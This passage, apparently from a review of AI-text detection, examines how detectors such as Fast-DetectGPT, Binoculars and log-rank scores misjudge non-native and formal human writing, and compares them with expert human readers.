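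Editing made Fast-DetectGPT flag more manuscripts, which seems to contradict the 2023 result that more native-sounding text gets fewer flags. The likely reason is that learners' simple vocabulary lowers surprisal, while their mistakes raise it. ChatGPT's edits in the 2023 study made the vocabulary richer. The professional editors corrected mistakes but hardly changed the variety of words, as Park and colleagues found in a sample of 6,000 pairs.

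In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) tested grammar correction separately, using a trained classifier. Minimal corrections to non-native essays raised the classifier's estimated probability that a machine wrote them by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for writing that was already fluent. A student who fixes an essay's grammar can therefore make it read more naturally to a teacher while raising the detector's estimate that it was machine-written.

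### Formal writing by native speakers

The same problem affects polished writing by native speakers. Smirnov measured how often each score ranks a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one. A value of 0.5 means no preference:

| Score | Formal text ranked as more machine-like |
| --- | --- |
| Log-rank | 0.907 |
| Average surprisal | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

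Log-rank uses each token's position in the model's list of candidates instead of its probability. Smirnov says the first two scores measure only how predictable a text is, not how likely a person would be to write it. He concludes that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars avoid the bias. That is nearly true for Binoculars, but Fast-DetectGPT is about as far below 0.5 as average surprisal is above it, so it disadvantages informal writers instead.

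Smirnov also argues that trained detectors can't avoid the bias if they have to recognise text from new models, because predictability is the main signal that carries over between models. Across 56 deployed detectors, fairness to formal writers and performance on unfamiliar models had a rank correlation of −0.85. This is strong evidence of a trade-off among existing detectors, but it doesn't rule out a better design.

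Some of the apparent bias against groups may come from the conditions in which they write. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that regimented writing looks more machine-like, whoever writes it. TOEFL test-takers answer a set question under exam conditions, so native speakers taking the same exam would be a fairer comparison than eighth-graders.

Experienced readers can do much better than most of these scores. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* describes a 2025 study in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 non-fiction articles and outperformed most detectors. The study used English articles and didn't test whether such readers would also judge learners' writing fairly, which may look unusual to them for other reasons.
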